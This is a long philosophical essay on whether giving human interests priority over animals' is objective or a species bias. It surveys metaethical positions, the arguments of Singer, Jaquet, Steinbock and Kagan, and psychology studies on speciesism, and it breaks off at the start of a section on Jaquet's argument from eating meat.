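# Are Human Values Objective or Biased Toward Humans?

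## The question and the terms it needs

Most people give human interests more weight than the interests of other animals, even when the interests are much alike. Some philosophers think this preference reflects a truth about the worth of human beings, and others think it is a prejudice in favour of the group doing the judging. The dispute belongs partly to animal ethics, the study of how humans ought to treat other animals, and partly to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true. It also raises the question of whether an intelligent being with no human ancestry or upbringing would have any reason to share human values.

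In *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, the philosopher François Jaquet describes a man called Hugh, who enjoys listening to Chopin, and a pig called Pete, who enjoys wallowing in mud. He stipulates that their interests are equal, meaning that the music adds exactly as much to Hugh's well-being as the mud adds to Pete's. Suppose a farmer has one free afternoon and can either mend Hugh's record player or fill Pete's wallow. Many people would probably mend the record player. Some would have side reasons, such as the chance that Hugh might return the favour, but suppose the farmer chooses Hugh only because Hugh is human.

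This choice raises three separate questions. The question of origin is whether the farmer's preference came from evolution, upbringing, or a lifetime of eating pork. The question of truth is whether human interests really count for more, independently of what anyone thinks. The question of acceptance is whether a non-human agent, such as an intelligent visitor from another planet who knew everything about Hugh and Pete, would agree with the farmer.

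The origin of a belief does not by itself determine whether it is true. People often confuse the two, usually by arguing that human values can only be human opinions because they come from human evolution. But humans also owe their ability to count to evolution and schooling, and that does not make it a matter of opinion that seven is a prime number. A belief's history bears on its justification only if we add a premise about what kind of history it was.

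Whether a moral claim is true is also a separate question from whether anyone accepts it. Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, opposes the view that there are independent moral truths, and illustrates that view with the claim that Hitler was morally depraved. On this view, the claim is true whatever stance Hitler or anyone else might take toward it, now or after reflection. Hitler could have reflected for as long as he liked and remained unmoved, and the claim would still have been true. Complete agreement is also possible without independent moral truth. If every intelligent species came to value promise-keeping because it helped them trade, they would all agree, and the usefulness of promises would be enough to explain why.

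### Speciesism, absolute and relative

Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" to draw a parallel with racism. Peter Singer, who argues in *Animal Liberation* for impartiality (equal weight for like interests, whoever has them), included a judgment in his definition, calling speciesism a "prejudice or attitude of bias". Jeroen Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, objects to definitions that make speciesism unjustified from the start, because whether it is defensible is what is in dispute. He prefers to separate the description from the evaluation. In the neutral sense, speciesism is giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species, whether or not that is wrong. The farmer who picks Hugh for being human is a speciesist in this sense.

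Two parts of that definition need care. The first is "giving weight", which a person can do without holding a theory. Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, imagines a man named Buck who treats white people better than black people and has never thought about anyone's moral status. Buck is plainly a racist, so if speciesism is the counterpart of racism, the farmer can be a speciesist without believing that humans are superior.

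The second is "because of its species". Someone who favours Hugh because Hugh is rational and self-aware is a personist, who thinks that the capacities of a person matter and species does not. Shelly Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, argues that most people hold a related view and are not speciesists. His example, which Jaquet quotes and disputes, is Superman, who is not human. Kagan doubts that many people think Superman's pain counts for less for that reason.

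Jaquet, following Kagan, distinguishes two versions of speciesism. Absolute species preference is the claim that humans matter more than other creatures from every point of view, so that anyone, human or not, ought to put human interests first. Relative species preference is the claim that each agent may favour its own species because it belongs to that species. Stronger versions of the relative view make this a duty. Jaquet points out that Jill being Jim's daughter does not make her interests more important than other children's in any absolute way; it only suggests that Jim owes them special consideration. A defender of the relative view thinks that humans stand to one another somewhat as Jim stands to Jill. Bernard Williams's defence of loyalty to fellow humans is a relative view.

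A human who favours humans acts the same way on either principle, so the difference shows mainly when somebody else chooses. The visitor from another planet might come across two drowning swimmers, one human and one of its own kind, and be able to save only one. It could accept the relative principle and save its own kind without error, just as a human on the shore could save the human. On the absolute principle, the visitor would be wrong not to save the human. A third traveller, belonging to neither species, would get no guidance from the relative principle, but the absolute principle would require it to save the human.

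So even if every reasoner accepted relative species preference, the principle would lead only humans to give humans priority. Showing that any rational being must accept it therefore does not by itself show that every rational being must put humans first.

### What could make a value true

Whether the farmer could be right about Hugh depends on what moral truth is, if there is any. Suppose that only humans hold the conviction that human interests come first. The main positions in metaethics have different consequences for such a value.

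Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks, feels or would accept on reflection. On their view the number of species that share a value is no test of it. Priority for humans might be a truth that other species miss, or a falsehood that humans find convenient. Realists divide over what moral facts are:

- Naturalists, as Street describes them, take moral facts to be identical with or constituted by natural facts, much as water is identical with H₂O, and to play a part in causal explanations. A value that only humans hold is then true if it picks out the right natural property. If that property were, say, well-being wherever it occurs, Pete's mud would count exactly as much as Hugh's Chopin.
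- Non-naturalists take moral facts to be irreducible to natural facts and to play no part in causal explanations. Priority for humans could be one of these further facts. But no survey of human or alien psychology would settle the matter, and the non-naturalist owes some account of how humans came to know it.

Error theorists agree with realists that moral claims are meant to state facts, but deny that moral facts exist. On their view, the claim that humans deserve priority is untrue, and so is the claim that Pete's interests deserve equal weight.

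Expressivists think that moral sentences mainly express attitudes, such as approval or a commitment to act, and do not describe a moral reality. On this view, a value that only humans hold is an attitude, so a nonhuman visitor who lacks it has not missed any fact. Humans can still condemn what the visitor does. Most expressivists also think they can call their own moral views true, if they only mean to affirm them.

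Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to a framework, such as the standards of a culture. "Human interests come first" might be true relative to human standards and false relative to the visitor's. Relativism is easy to confuse with relative species preference, which is a single principle about whom an agent may favour. A realist can consistently believe that this principle is true for everyone.

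Constructivists hold that moral truths are fixed by what follows from the standpoint of agents who value things. Humean constructivists start from each agent's own values, so it could be true for the farmer but not for the visitor that humans have priority. Kantian constructivists start from agency as such, so they accept a value held by humans alone only if every agent, human or not, is committed to it by being an agent.

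Academic philosophers lean toward moral realism. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, has twice asked them, "Meta-ethics: moral realism or moral anti-realism?" In 2009, according to its *Preliminary Survey results*, 525 of 931 respondents (56.4 per cent) accepted or leaned toward realism and 27.7 per cent toward anti-realism. In 2020, according to its *Survey Results*, the figures were 62.1 per cent and 26.1 per cent of the 1,719 who answered. PhilPapers warns against comparing the two sets of results, because the populations differed, and the 2020 percentages leave out people who skipped the question or did not know the issue well enough.

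The wording also leaves "realism" undefined. A more detailed question in 2020 allowed respondents to endorse more than one answer. Of the 1,024 respondents, 31.6 per cent endorsed naturalist realism, 26.6 per cent non-naturalism, 20.8 per cent constructivism, 10.6 per cent expressivism and 5.3 per cent error theory. Relativism was not an option. Between 52 and 58 per cent chose at least one of the realist options, somewhat fewer than called themselves realists on the simpler question. The samples were different, but some constructivists may also think of themselves as realists.

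On environmental ethics, 51 per cent of the 890 who answered leaned toward a non-anthropocentric view and 42 per cent toward an anthropocentric (human-centred) one, so the results are not evidence that most philosophers think human interests come first. Respondents were almost evenly split on moral motivation, with 41 per cent for internalism, roughly the view that a sincere moral judgement brings some motivation with it, and 39 per cent for externalism, its denial. This split matters for the question of acceptance because, if externalists are right, the visitor could know that it ought to help Hugh and feel no inclination to do so.

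### Reflective equilibrium and debunking

Philosophers who want to test a value, whatever they think makes it true, usually begin by checking it against their other values. They aim for reflective equilibrium, the state in which an agent's particular judgements and general principles have been adjusted until they agree. The farmer might start with the judgement that Hugh's music comes first and the principle that merely bodily differences never affect how much an interest counts. If being human is a merely bodily matter, these conflict. He can give up the judgement, restrict the principle, or look for a further difference between Hugh and Pete that explains why the principle does not apply. Each option has consequences for other cases, so he has to keep adjusting until his beliefs about all of them are consistent.

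For a realist, reflective equilibrium is a method of inquiry, and a coherent set of moral views may still be mistaken. A constructivist can give it a larger role. Street describes a view on which someone has a reason to do something if and only if they would judge, in reflective equilibrium, that they have that reason. On this view, people can be wrong about their reasons today, because their current judgements may not survive reflection, but they cannot be wrong once reflection is complete.

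The procedure does not guarantee that different agents will reach the same views. The farmer and the visitor begin with different judgements, and each might reach a coherent position that the other rejects. Moral convergence is the claim that sufficiently informed and reflective agents would reach the same moral views whatever their origins. This claim needs a separate argument, because coherence alone does not establish it.

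A debunking argument works from the outside. Where reflective equilibrium tests a belief against other beliefs, a debunker looks at what caused it. Hopster, drawing on work by Guy Kahane, gives the general form, which in slightly different words is this:

1. Process X explains why people have the moral intuition that P.
2. X is an off-track process, meaning that it does not tend to lead people to the truth about P.
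3. Therefore the intuition that P is unjustified.

The conclusion is about justification, so P may still be true even if the process behind the intuition had nothing to do with its truth, and someone might have other grounds for P. Hopster illustrates the argument with moral intuitions that arise from disgust. Disgust evolved to protect people from harmful food and parasites and only later acquired a role in moral judgement, so there is little reason to expect it to track what is right and wrong. He thinks intuitions in favour of one's own species are also a promising target for this kind of argument, because they tend to benefit whoever has them, whether or not they are true.

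Both premises can be hard to establish. For the first, a debunker has to show that X is the main explanation for the belief. Jaquet has argued elsewhere that belief in human priority results from the discomfort of people who eat meat but care about animals. Hopster finds this interesting but replies that it is difficult to say how much of the belief this discomfort explains. If people would favour Hugh even in a world of vegetarians, the argument is much weaker.

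The second premise depends on metaethics, because judging whether a process is off-track requires some idea of what makes moral claims true. If moral truths are independent of all human attitudes, natural selection looks like a poor guide to them, unless it somehow favoured ancestors who could grasp them. Street's dilemma for realists rests on this point. If moral truths depend on what an agent values, as Humean constructivists believe, the processes that shaped the farmer's values also helped to shape the moral truths that hold for him. Learning the origins of his preference for Hugh need not undermine it, provided he still held it on reflection. But he would then have no reason to expect the visitor to share it.

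## Equal pains: Singer's case against species preference

Jaquet stipulates that Hugh's music and Pete's mud are equal, whereas Peter Singer's best-known example starts with two unequal pains and adjusts them until they match. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), he imagines slapping a horse across the rump with an open hand. The horse presumably feels little pain because its skin is thick. An equally hard slap would make a baby cry, so it is worse to slap the baby. But there must be some harder blow, perhaps with a heavy stick, that would hurt the horse as much as the slap hurts the baby. Singer argues that if it is wrong to cause a baby that much pain for no good reason, it is just as wrong to cause it to a horse.

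The harder blow removes the most obvious reason for treating the two cases differently. Someone might still say that slapping the baby is worse because it upsets the parents or affects how the child grows up. Singer can agree, because he would count those further harms too. He claims that the two pains matter equally when considered on their own.

In practice, nobody knows how to match a blow to one species with an equally painful blow to another. Singer, in *All Animals Are Equal*, concedes that comparisons of suffering between species probably cannot be precise, but he thinks rough ones are enough. He argues that even if people stopped hurting animals only where they were quite certain that humans would lose far less than the animals gained, they would still have to make radical changes to their diet, farming, experiments, hunting, circuses and zoos.

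### The steps of the argument

Singer's case rests on four claims:

1. Moral judgements are universalizable. Someone who judges one case must judge every relevantly similar case the same way, whoever is on the receiving end.
2. Like interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them.
3. Species is not in itself a relevant difference between two interests.
4. Favouring an interest because of its owner's species is therefore the same kind of mistake as favouring it because of race or sex.

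*Wszystkie zwierzęta są równe* (Singer, 2023), a Polish translation of the opening of *Animal Liberation Now*, draws on R. M. Hare for the first claim. Hare, who held the chair of moral philosophy at Oxford when Singer studied there, argued that to make a sincere ethical judgement, people must be willing to put themselves in the position of everyone it affects and still want the judgement carried out. Someone about to hit a horse with a stick therefore has to imagine being the horse and receiving the blow.

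Universalizability alone does not lead to equal consideration. The rules "human pain counts double, whoever is judging" and "everyone may favour their own species" are both universal in form, because they apply to everyone and mention no particular individual. Hare's test is more demanding, because the speciesist has to accept the rule while imagining life as a horse, and most people would find that hard. But a determined speciesist might still accept the rule, like the fanatical Nazi Hare discussed, who would want to be killed if he turned out to be Jewish.

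Singer bases his case for equal consideration mainly on equality among humans. People differ in intelligence, strength, kindness and even how much pain they can feel, so equality would be false if it meant that everyone had the same abilities. Singer concludes that equality is a rule about how to treat people, not a description of them. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him the lord of other people. Singer argues that if greater intelligence does not entitle one human to use another, it cannot entitle humans to use animals.

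Giving interests equal consideration can require treating individuals differently. Concern for a child may require teaching it to read, while concern for a pig may require only food, space and the company of other pigs. After Mary Wollstonecraft defended the rights of women in 1792, the philosopher Thomas Taylor published an anonymous parody defending the rights of "brutes", on the assumption that rights for animals were absurd. The fact that women can use a vote and dogs cannot is not enough to answer him, because, as Singer points out, small children cannot use a vote either and their interests still count.

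The third claim depends on what it takes to have interests. Kicking a stone along the road doesn't harm its interests, because nothing that happens to a stone can make it better or worse off. A mouse has an interest in not being kicked, because it would suffer. Singer concludes that the ability to suffer or enjoy things is both necessary and sufficient for having interests, and that no other criterion, such as reason or language, can justify ignoring them.

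Ryder's word "speciesism" was meant to make the fourth claim vivid. He used it in *Victims of Science* (1975), Singer adopted it, and by 1986 it was in the *Oxford English Dictionary*. Singer now also recognises a secondary form of speciesism, in which people give more weight to the interests of one animal species, such as dogs, than to the similar interests of another, such as pigs.

### Weighing pains and lives

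Suppose a vet has one dose of painkiller, which would spare either a stable hand with a sprained wrist 10 units of pain or a horse with colic 30 units. The numbers are invented and represent how much pain each would feel. An impartial vet gives both equal consideration by comparing the numbers as they are, while a speciesist vet first multiplies the human's pain by some number greater than one.

| Human multiplier | Stable hand | Horse | Who gets the dose |
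|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 10 | 30 | the horse |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | a tie |
| 5 | 50 | 30 | the stable hand |

The verdict changes once the multiplier on human pain passes 3, the ratio of the horse's pain to the human's. In Singer's example the pains are equal, so the threshold is 1, and even a slight preference for humans makes the baby's pain count for more. Animal pain still matters with a multiplier of 5. If the same dose could treat two horses with colic, it would spare them a total of 60 units, and even the speciesist vet should choose the horses. To avoid that result, the vet would have to claim that no amount of animal pain outweighs a human's, which is a much stronger view than most speciesists need.

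Equal consideration does not imply that a horse's life is worth as much as a human's, because it applies to similar interests, and a human and a horse may not have a similar interest in staying alive. A woman who dies at thirty may lose a career she has trained for and the chance to see her children grow up. If a horse cannot make such plans, it loses less by dying, even though a blow may hurt it just as much. The comparison depends on what each individual stands to lose, and being human adds no weight in itself. Singer accepts that some animals might therefore have more to lose than some severely impaired humans.

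Steinbock (1978), in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, doubts that the value of a life and the value of suffering can be separated in this way. She argues that if we value human lives more because of what humans can do, we should also care more about human suffering, because people need to be reasonably free from pain to use their abilities. This is a good point about chronic pain, since a month of migraine might keep a composer from writing a symphony. But Singer can count the lost symphony as an additional harm without giving the headache itself extra weight. The slap to the baby is too brief to interrupt any such work.

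### Capacities and species overlap

The human in Singer's example is a baby, who has not yet developed the traits that many people would say make humans matter more: rationality, self-awareness and moral responsibility. Jeremy Bentham observed in the eighteenth century that a grown horse or dog is more rational and easier to converse with than a month-old infant. Rationality therefore would not justify giving the baby extra weight over such an animal.

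Philosophers call this the argument from species overlap, a name Harlan Miller suggested in 2002 to replace "argument from marginal cases". Jaquet (2024), in *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense*, explains that a feature can justify human priority only if it matters morally and all humans, but no other animals, have it. All humans and no other animals have human parents, but this does not seem to matter morally. The ability to suffer matters morally, but many animals have it. The more promising candidates fail too, because babies are not rational, psychopaths lack a moral sense, and crows and beavers use tools.

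The overlap argument does not establish how we should resolve the inconsistency. We could resolve it by treating severely impaired humans as badly as we now treat pigs. Singer relies on his readers finding that intolerable, and nearly all of them do.

One way to defend species preference is to judge individuals by what is normal for their species. Stanley Benn, a philosopher Singer discusses, held that this justifies putting a human before an animal even when the human has lower mental abilities. But we do not usually think it fair to judge individuals by a group average. An employer who turned away a strong woman because most women could not lift the load would treat her unjustly. Benn would need to explain why averages matter more when the group is a species.

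Steinbock takes a different route. She agrees with Singer that appeals to "intrinsic dignity" are no substitute for an argument, and she agrees that a cat's pain is a reason not to pull its tail. But she thinks humans have a privileged moral position because of three capacities:

- Humans can be responsible for what they do.
- They can act on the recognition that other people's needs are reasons. If rats invade a house and bite the children, nobody can persuade them that they are being unjust.
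- They want to respect themselves and not merely be instruments of someone else's will. Slavery is an affront to a human even if the master is kind, which is not true of a horse.

Singer argued that if superior intelligence gave a being's interests more weight, clever people would count for more than others. Steinbock answers that a capacity can work as a threshold, so that everyone above a certain minimum gets the privileged status and further intelligence adds nothing. This is a fair reply, and it shows that human equality is compatible with giving humans priority over animals.

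It is less clear why crossing the threshold should make a pain count for more. Being able to reason about justice explains why humans can make promises and take blame, but it does not obviously explain why their burns matter more. Steinbock's best case is a choice between feeding starving children and starving dogs. She says that, on Singer's view, feeding the children first is like a Catholic charity feeding Catholics first. Yet we would admire the charity if it fed all children in the order they came, she argues, but not someone who fed dogs and children that way. She adds that she might love her own dog more than a strange child and still feel obliged to feed the child. Those reactions are hard to dismiss, but the case does not test whether equal pains count equally, because a starving child may die as well as suffer, and Singer already allows that a child may have more to lose by dying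 than a dog.

Steinbock admits that the overlap argument still needs an answer. She doubts that anyone will find a relevant difference that justifies experimenting on a chimpanzee instead of a human with lesser capacities. She answers that impaired humans depend on our care and that each of us can think, "That could be me." She grants that her horror at experimenting on them may not be a moral emotion, but she thinks it is not wrong to give special care to members of our own species.

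With this answer, she moves from absolute to relative species preference. The three capacities were supposed to give humans a status that anyone should recognise, whereas special care is something humans give each other. Steinbock says it is not racist to care specially for one's own race, but it is racist to fail in one's obligations to others because of their race. By the same test, caring specially for an impaired human does not show that using the chimpanzee instead is permissible.

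### Personism, prejudice and the real motive

Kagan responds to species overlap by widening the group of beings with special status. He attributes modal personism to most people. A modal person is someone who is rational and self-aware or could have been. This includes Superman and a human who would have become rational but for an injury before birth, but not ordinary pigs, which could never have become rational.

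Jaquet challenges modal personism with two cases. In the first, Grace and Jane have the same severe mental disability, but Grace's was caused by a problem in her embryonic development, while Jane's is genetic. Grace could have been rational and Jane, on the usual assumptions, could not. Modal personism therefore gives Grace's interests much more weight, although the two women have the same experiences and abilities. Kagan reports sharing the intuition that Grace's interests matter more, but Jaquet found nobody else who did. In the second case, a therapy that could make fish rational exists by 2040, but nobody uses it on them. Every fish would then be a modal person, because it could have been rational, yet its pain would be unchanged. It seems strange that inventing a treatment nobody uses could make a fish's pain matter more.

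Kagan also denies that speciesists must be prejudiced. On his account, people are prejudiced if they hold a belief on evidence they would reject elsewhere. Racists typically accept claims about intelligence or character on evidence they would find inadequate for anything else. But a speciesist may have the intuition that human interests count for more. If they also give weight to their moral intuitions on other subjects, Kagan says, they are not prejudiced in this case.

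*Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* reaches the same conclusion by another argument. It points to philosophers on both sides who are equally well informed, rational and sincere, and claims that people who recognise one another as such peers cannot reasonably accuse one another of prejudice. But the definition of a peer it borrows also requires them to be equally free from bias. Singer could accept that his opponents are clever and well read and still doubt that they are free from bias about their own species. Even if they are, their belief may be sincere and carefully considered but still false.

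Critics also attack the comparison with racism and sexism more directly. Francis and Norman, in *Some Animals Are More Equal Than Others*, object to putting animal liberation alongside women's liberation and racial equality, and Steinbock points out that sexists were wrong about women's abilities, whereas cows cannot benefit from schooling. Singer replies that correcting the facts would not be enough, because even if one race turned out to be less intelligent on average, its members' pain would matter just as much. This reply is persuasive to anyone who already thinks that human equality does not depend on ability. It has less force against Steinbock, because her threshold protects people of every race.

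Jaquet (2024) questions whether appeals to capacities could justify speciesism even if they succeeded on their own terms. He distinguishes direct defences, which claim that species matters in itself, from indirect defences, which appeal to something associated with species, such as rationality. Ryder's example is someone who justifies mistreating an armadillo by saying that it cannot talk and has no religion. Ryder reserved the term "strict speciesism" for mistreating it solely because it is an armadillo.

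Jaquet thinks direct defences fail for two reasons. First, being human is a biological property, like having a certain skin colour or number of legs, and such properties do not seem to affect how much someone matters. Second, species boundaries are arbitrary. If a man held his father's hand, and the father held his own father's, and so on back to the ancestor humans share with chimpanzees, there would be no obvious point in the line where the human species began. The second reason is weaker, because many important distinctions have no sharp boundary. The difference between a child and an adult matters, even though no particular second turns one into the other.

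Jaquet responds to indirect defences with what he calls the argument from discordance. Its main premise is that a feature can justify discriminating only on the basis of that feature. He imagines a planet where every bald alien is sad and every hairy one is happy, and supposes that the interests of the sad count for more. Rick favours bald aliens because they are sad, so he is not a racist, whereas someone who favoured them because they were bald would be, even though both would help exactly the same aliens. Likewise, rationality might justify favouring beings because they are rational, but it could not justify favouring them because they are human.

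Jaquet anticipates the objection that Rick might use baldness as a convenient sign of sadness. He replies that Rick would still be discriminating by sadness, and would stop relying on baldness once it became a bad guide. This gives us a way to test people's motives. In his 2025 paper, Jaquet imagines glasses that show a bright aura around anyone who is rational and self-aware. The glasses are sometimes wrong, but they are more reliable than judging by species. If people cared only about those capacities, they would put on the glasses and start treating humans without an aura as they now treat pigs, but Jaquet is surely right that most would not.

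Singer concludes that people favour humans first and mention rationality afterwards to justify it. He also cites experiments by the psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues, in which many participants favoured humans even over equally intelligent aliens. He argues that even if Kagan is right that people respect Superman, they could still be speciesists, just as a white woman who mistreats only black people is a racist even if she treats Asians fairly.

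The argument from discordance is about reasons for acting, and a personist can accept it and still favour most humans. If a farmer sincerely helps Hugh before Pete because Hugh is rational, Jaquet's principle gives him no reason to stop. To prove the farmer wrong, Singer still has to show that rationality does not make an equal interest count for more.

### If superior aliens used humans

Taking the animal's place in Hare's test is easier when humans are the animals. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth*, written in defence of animal experiments, describes a version of an old thought experiment that came up in a conversation with the philosopher Robert C. Jones. The Gorgons are aliens so advanced that our cities look like ant mounds to them and our physics seems trivial. They are considering painful experiments on humans to learn about the biology of the galaxy. Would these experiments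 be permissible?

Speaking of Research answers that it depends on whether the Gorgons have a morality. If they don't, asking what they would think of the experiments makes no more sense than asking a lion about killing a gazelle. If they do, it argues, they will recognise humans as fellow moral agents who understand the golden rule, and leave them alone. But an agent can have a morality without holding these particular principles. Humans have a morality, and many approve of animal experiments. The Gorgons might think moral agency begins at a level of insight no human has reached.

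Even if the Gorgons spared moral agents, this would not protect every human. Jones objected in the comments that "all moral agents are equal" and "all humans are equal" are different claims. A Gorgon who accepted only the first could leave adults alone and experiment on babies.

The reversal does not refute absolute species preference, but it shows that the view lacks a supporting reason that the Gorgons could not turn against us. If humans really do matter more from every point of view, the Gorgons are wrong to experiment on us. But a Gorgon can make the same claim for Gorgons. We could argue that human priority seems obvious to us, or that we are cleverer than pigs, but Gorgon priority may seem just as obvious to the Gorgons, and they are cleverer than us. A defender of absolute preference could fall back on Steinbock's threshold, but would then give up the claim that being human is what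 matters.

Relative species preference avoids this problem because it lets the Gorgons favour Gorgons. But if it also permits them to experiment on us, we could not say they were wronging us by putting their knowledge before our pain. We could only fight back, just as they could fight for themselves. The position is consistent, and some of its defenders may accept this result. Speaking of Research ends by quoting Bernard Williams, who thought the only question left in such a conflict would be which side you are on.

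A milder relative view avoids that result. Jim may save his daughter Jill before another child, but he may not take the other child's kidney to save her. If species loyalty works the same way, a Gorgon doctor may treat Gorgon patients first but may not cut up humans to cure them. Humans could likewise rescue humans first but could not cut up rats, unless rats have weaker protection for some further reason. So relative preference can justify helping one's own species first without permitting the experiments that the defender of animal research wanted it to permit.

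### Consistency or moral truth

Singer's argument does not openly rely on moral realism. His chapter *Equality for Animals?* argues that people who accept equal consideration as the basis of human equality are committed to extending it beyond humans. Hare did not think moral judgements describe independent facts, and he derived universalizability from the meaning of moral words. An expressivist could treat the argument as a demand for consistent attitudes, and a Humean constructivist could say its conclusion is true for anyone whose values support equality among humans.

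Consistency alone troubles many people, because they believe that race and intelligence do not affect how much a person's pain matters, and they cannot readily explain why species should. Carruthers, in *Utilitarianism and Animal Suffering*, notes that Singer does not explicitly assume utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, because he wants to persuade people with any moral theory. But Carruthers thinks the argument has no force against contractualists, who believe that moral rules are those rational agents would agree on. Contractualists can explain human equality by saying that humans, unlike animals, are parties to the agreement.

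A speciesist might also be consistent. Suppose someone reflects for years on babies, horses, chimpanzees and Gorgons, and still holds, as a basic belief, that human pain counts for more. Singer needs more than an appeal to consistency to show that this person is mistaken. The same is true of a Gorgon who never believed in human equality and so has no such belief to extend to horses. Singer could appeal to realism, as he did in later work that draws on Henry Sidgwick, or to a Kantian argument that every agent is committed to impartiality.

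## Human lives against animal lives: choice experiments

A speciesist who has reflected for years and still thinks human pain counts for more would be hard to refute by appealing to consistency alone. But few people have examined the belief that carefully, and many may not know why they hold it. Psychologists have looked for its sources by asking people whom they would save in an emergency. Their results mainly concern where the belief comes from, but François Jaquet has used them to argue that it is unjustified.

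### Children, adults and sinking boats

In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) told children and American adults that two boats were sinking, that nobody on board could swim, and that they could save only one boat. One boat carried humans and the other dogs or pigs. Participants chose between one human and one, two, ten or a hundred animals, and between one animal and two, ten or a hundred humans. They could also answer "can't decide". The researchers also asked about worms and plates to check that the children were not simply picking whichever boat held more.

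The main study analysed answers from 207 children aged five to nine and 222 adults. Seventy-one per cent of the children chose to save a hundred dogs over one human, and many seemed to value a dog's life as much as a human's. They valued pigs less than dogs, but most still chose to save ten pigs over one human. Most adults chose to save one human even over a hundred animals.

To compare the groups, the researchers gave each choice log₂(2*x*) points, where *x* is the larger number of beings in the dilemma. This gives more weight to choices with more lives at stake, but keeps the largest numbers from dominating the total. Someone who saved one human over one, two, ten and a hundred dogs would get 1 + 2 + 4.32 + 7.64 = 14.96 points, the highest possible score. Someone who treated humans and dogs alike would score zero, and someone who always put dogs first would score −14.96.

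Children might save dogs because they like dogs, not because they think it is right. In a second study, the researchers therefore asked 61 children and 64 adults which boat "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would save. The children again put humans first less often than the adults did.

Wilks and colleagues conclude that people probably learn to think of humans as far more important than animals, perhaps as they discover how many uses we have for animals. The age difference fits this explanation, but the researchers compared people of different ages instead of following the same children as they grew up. In the boat choices, an adult may also reason that a human passenger has decades of plans to lose, which Singer would accept as a relevant difference between the two deaths. A six-year-old may not think of this. Some of the gap could therefore come from what adults know about human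 lives rather than from extra weight they give to being human.

*The developmental origins of moral concern* reports how much children said they cared about each of 24 kinds of being and object when they didn't have to choose between them. The age differences were mixed. Older children cared more than younger ones about sick children, people in wheelchairs and trees, but less about cats.

Other researchers have found similar age differences in Europe. According to *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age*, a Polish study replicated the boat result. In Britain, nine- to eleven-year-olds scored lower than adults on a measure of speciesism and were more likely to classify farmed animals as pets than as food. *Becoming speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to Spain and used humans and monkeys of varying mental capacity to separate the effects of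 species and capacity.

In Poland, Britain and Spain, many children know dogs as pets and see pigs mostly in picture books. Children whose families slaughter their own animals might answer differently. The evidence on adults covers more countries. Wilks and colleagues cite the Moral Machine experiment, a very large international study of dilemmas for driverless cars, in which saving humans over animals and saving the greater number were the two strongest preferences worldwide.

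### Measuring speciesism

Emergencies are rare, and people's attitudes to animals show up more often in what they eat and what they think the law should allow. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019), in *The moral standing of animals*, developed a Speciesism Scale to measure these attitudes. People rate their agreement with six statements from 1 to 7. One is that humans may use animals however they want, and another, which is reverse-scored, is that chimpanzees should have basic legal rights. A sample of 1,122 Americans averaged about 3.6, slightly below the midpoint of 4.

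Scores on the scale predicted what people did as well as what they said. They helped predict whether people would give money or time to help animals and which foods they chose, even after the researchers controlled for related attitudes. People still valued some species less than others after the researchers controlled for how intelligent and sentient people believed the animals to be.

High scorers also tend to express more racism, sexism and homophobia. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, trace part of the connection to social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others. This supports Ryder's and Singer's comparison as a claim about psychology, but it does not show that speciesism is wrong, because two attitudes can tend to occur together even if only one of them is wrong.

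### Species or mental capacity

If people favour humans because humans are rational and self-aware, they are closer to personism than to speciesism. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people favour humans for this reason in six studies with 2,217 participants. In one study, 250 Americans read about research on chimpanzees' mental abilities and about the possibility of training chimpanzees to do much more. They then had to choose between a human and a chimpanzee who both needed urgent help. Their mental abilities varied across the descriptions, and in some the chimpanzee equalled or surpassed the human.

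Most participants still put the human first. They gave some weight to mental capacity and, when everything else was equal, tended to favour the more capable individual. But capacity mattered more when they were judging animals than humans. *Humans first* treats this as a form of speciesism in itself, because animals then need mental capacity to earn the standing that humans get automatically.

Someone might favour an impaired human because humans are normally rational, as Stanley Benn did. To test this, another study replaced the chimpanzees with extraterrestrials from species whose typical members had either advanced or basic mental capacities. Participants still tended to favour humans over aliens from the more advanced species. This counts against Kagan's claim that most people are modal personists, because a rational alien is a person by his definition, so modal personists should not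 favour a human over one.

Participants also judged whom a non-human should save. Many thought that everyone, human or not, should put their own species first (relative species preference). They would presumably have let the visitor from another planet rescue the swimmer of its own kind. Others tended to think that humans had greater value from any point of view (absolute species preference). Ordinary belief in human priority therefore seems to contain both principles, although they conflict when a non-human has to choose between a human and a member of its own species.

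Kahane and Caviola (2022) describe a more extreme result in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* People gave humans greater protection than animals even when the humans could no longer suffer and arguably had no interests. The speciesist vet in the last section multiplied human pain by some number greater than one, but that would give no extra protection to humans who feel no pain. If these answers reflect what people really believe, people not only give human interests extra weight but also seem to think that a human body or a human life deserves protection whether or not anything can still be good or bad for the person.

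These studies depend on participants believing what the researchers tell them. Someone who reads that a chimpanzee is as intelligent as a human may understand the sentence without believing it. The researchers excluded 46 people who failed attention or comprehension checks, leaving 250 participants, but such checks cannot detect disbelief. Participants may also have thought about the human's grieving family, since they were not asked to ignore it. Still, it would be surprising if disbelief and concern for the family explained why people favoured humans over chimpanzees, over intelligent aliens and in cases where the human could feel nothing.

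### Jaquet's argument from eating meat

Showing that people are speciesists does not show that they are mistaken. A defender of species preference can even use its popularity as an argument, following the philosopher G. E. Moore. Moore thought he was more certain that he had hands than of any premise a sceptic could use to prove that he didn't know it. Similarly, someone might find every premise in Singer's argument less certain than the claim that humans matter more than animals. In *Against Moorean Defences of Speciesism*, Jaquet (2023) replies that such confidence matters only if it comes from a respectable source, and he thinks it comes from two bad ones.

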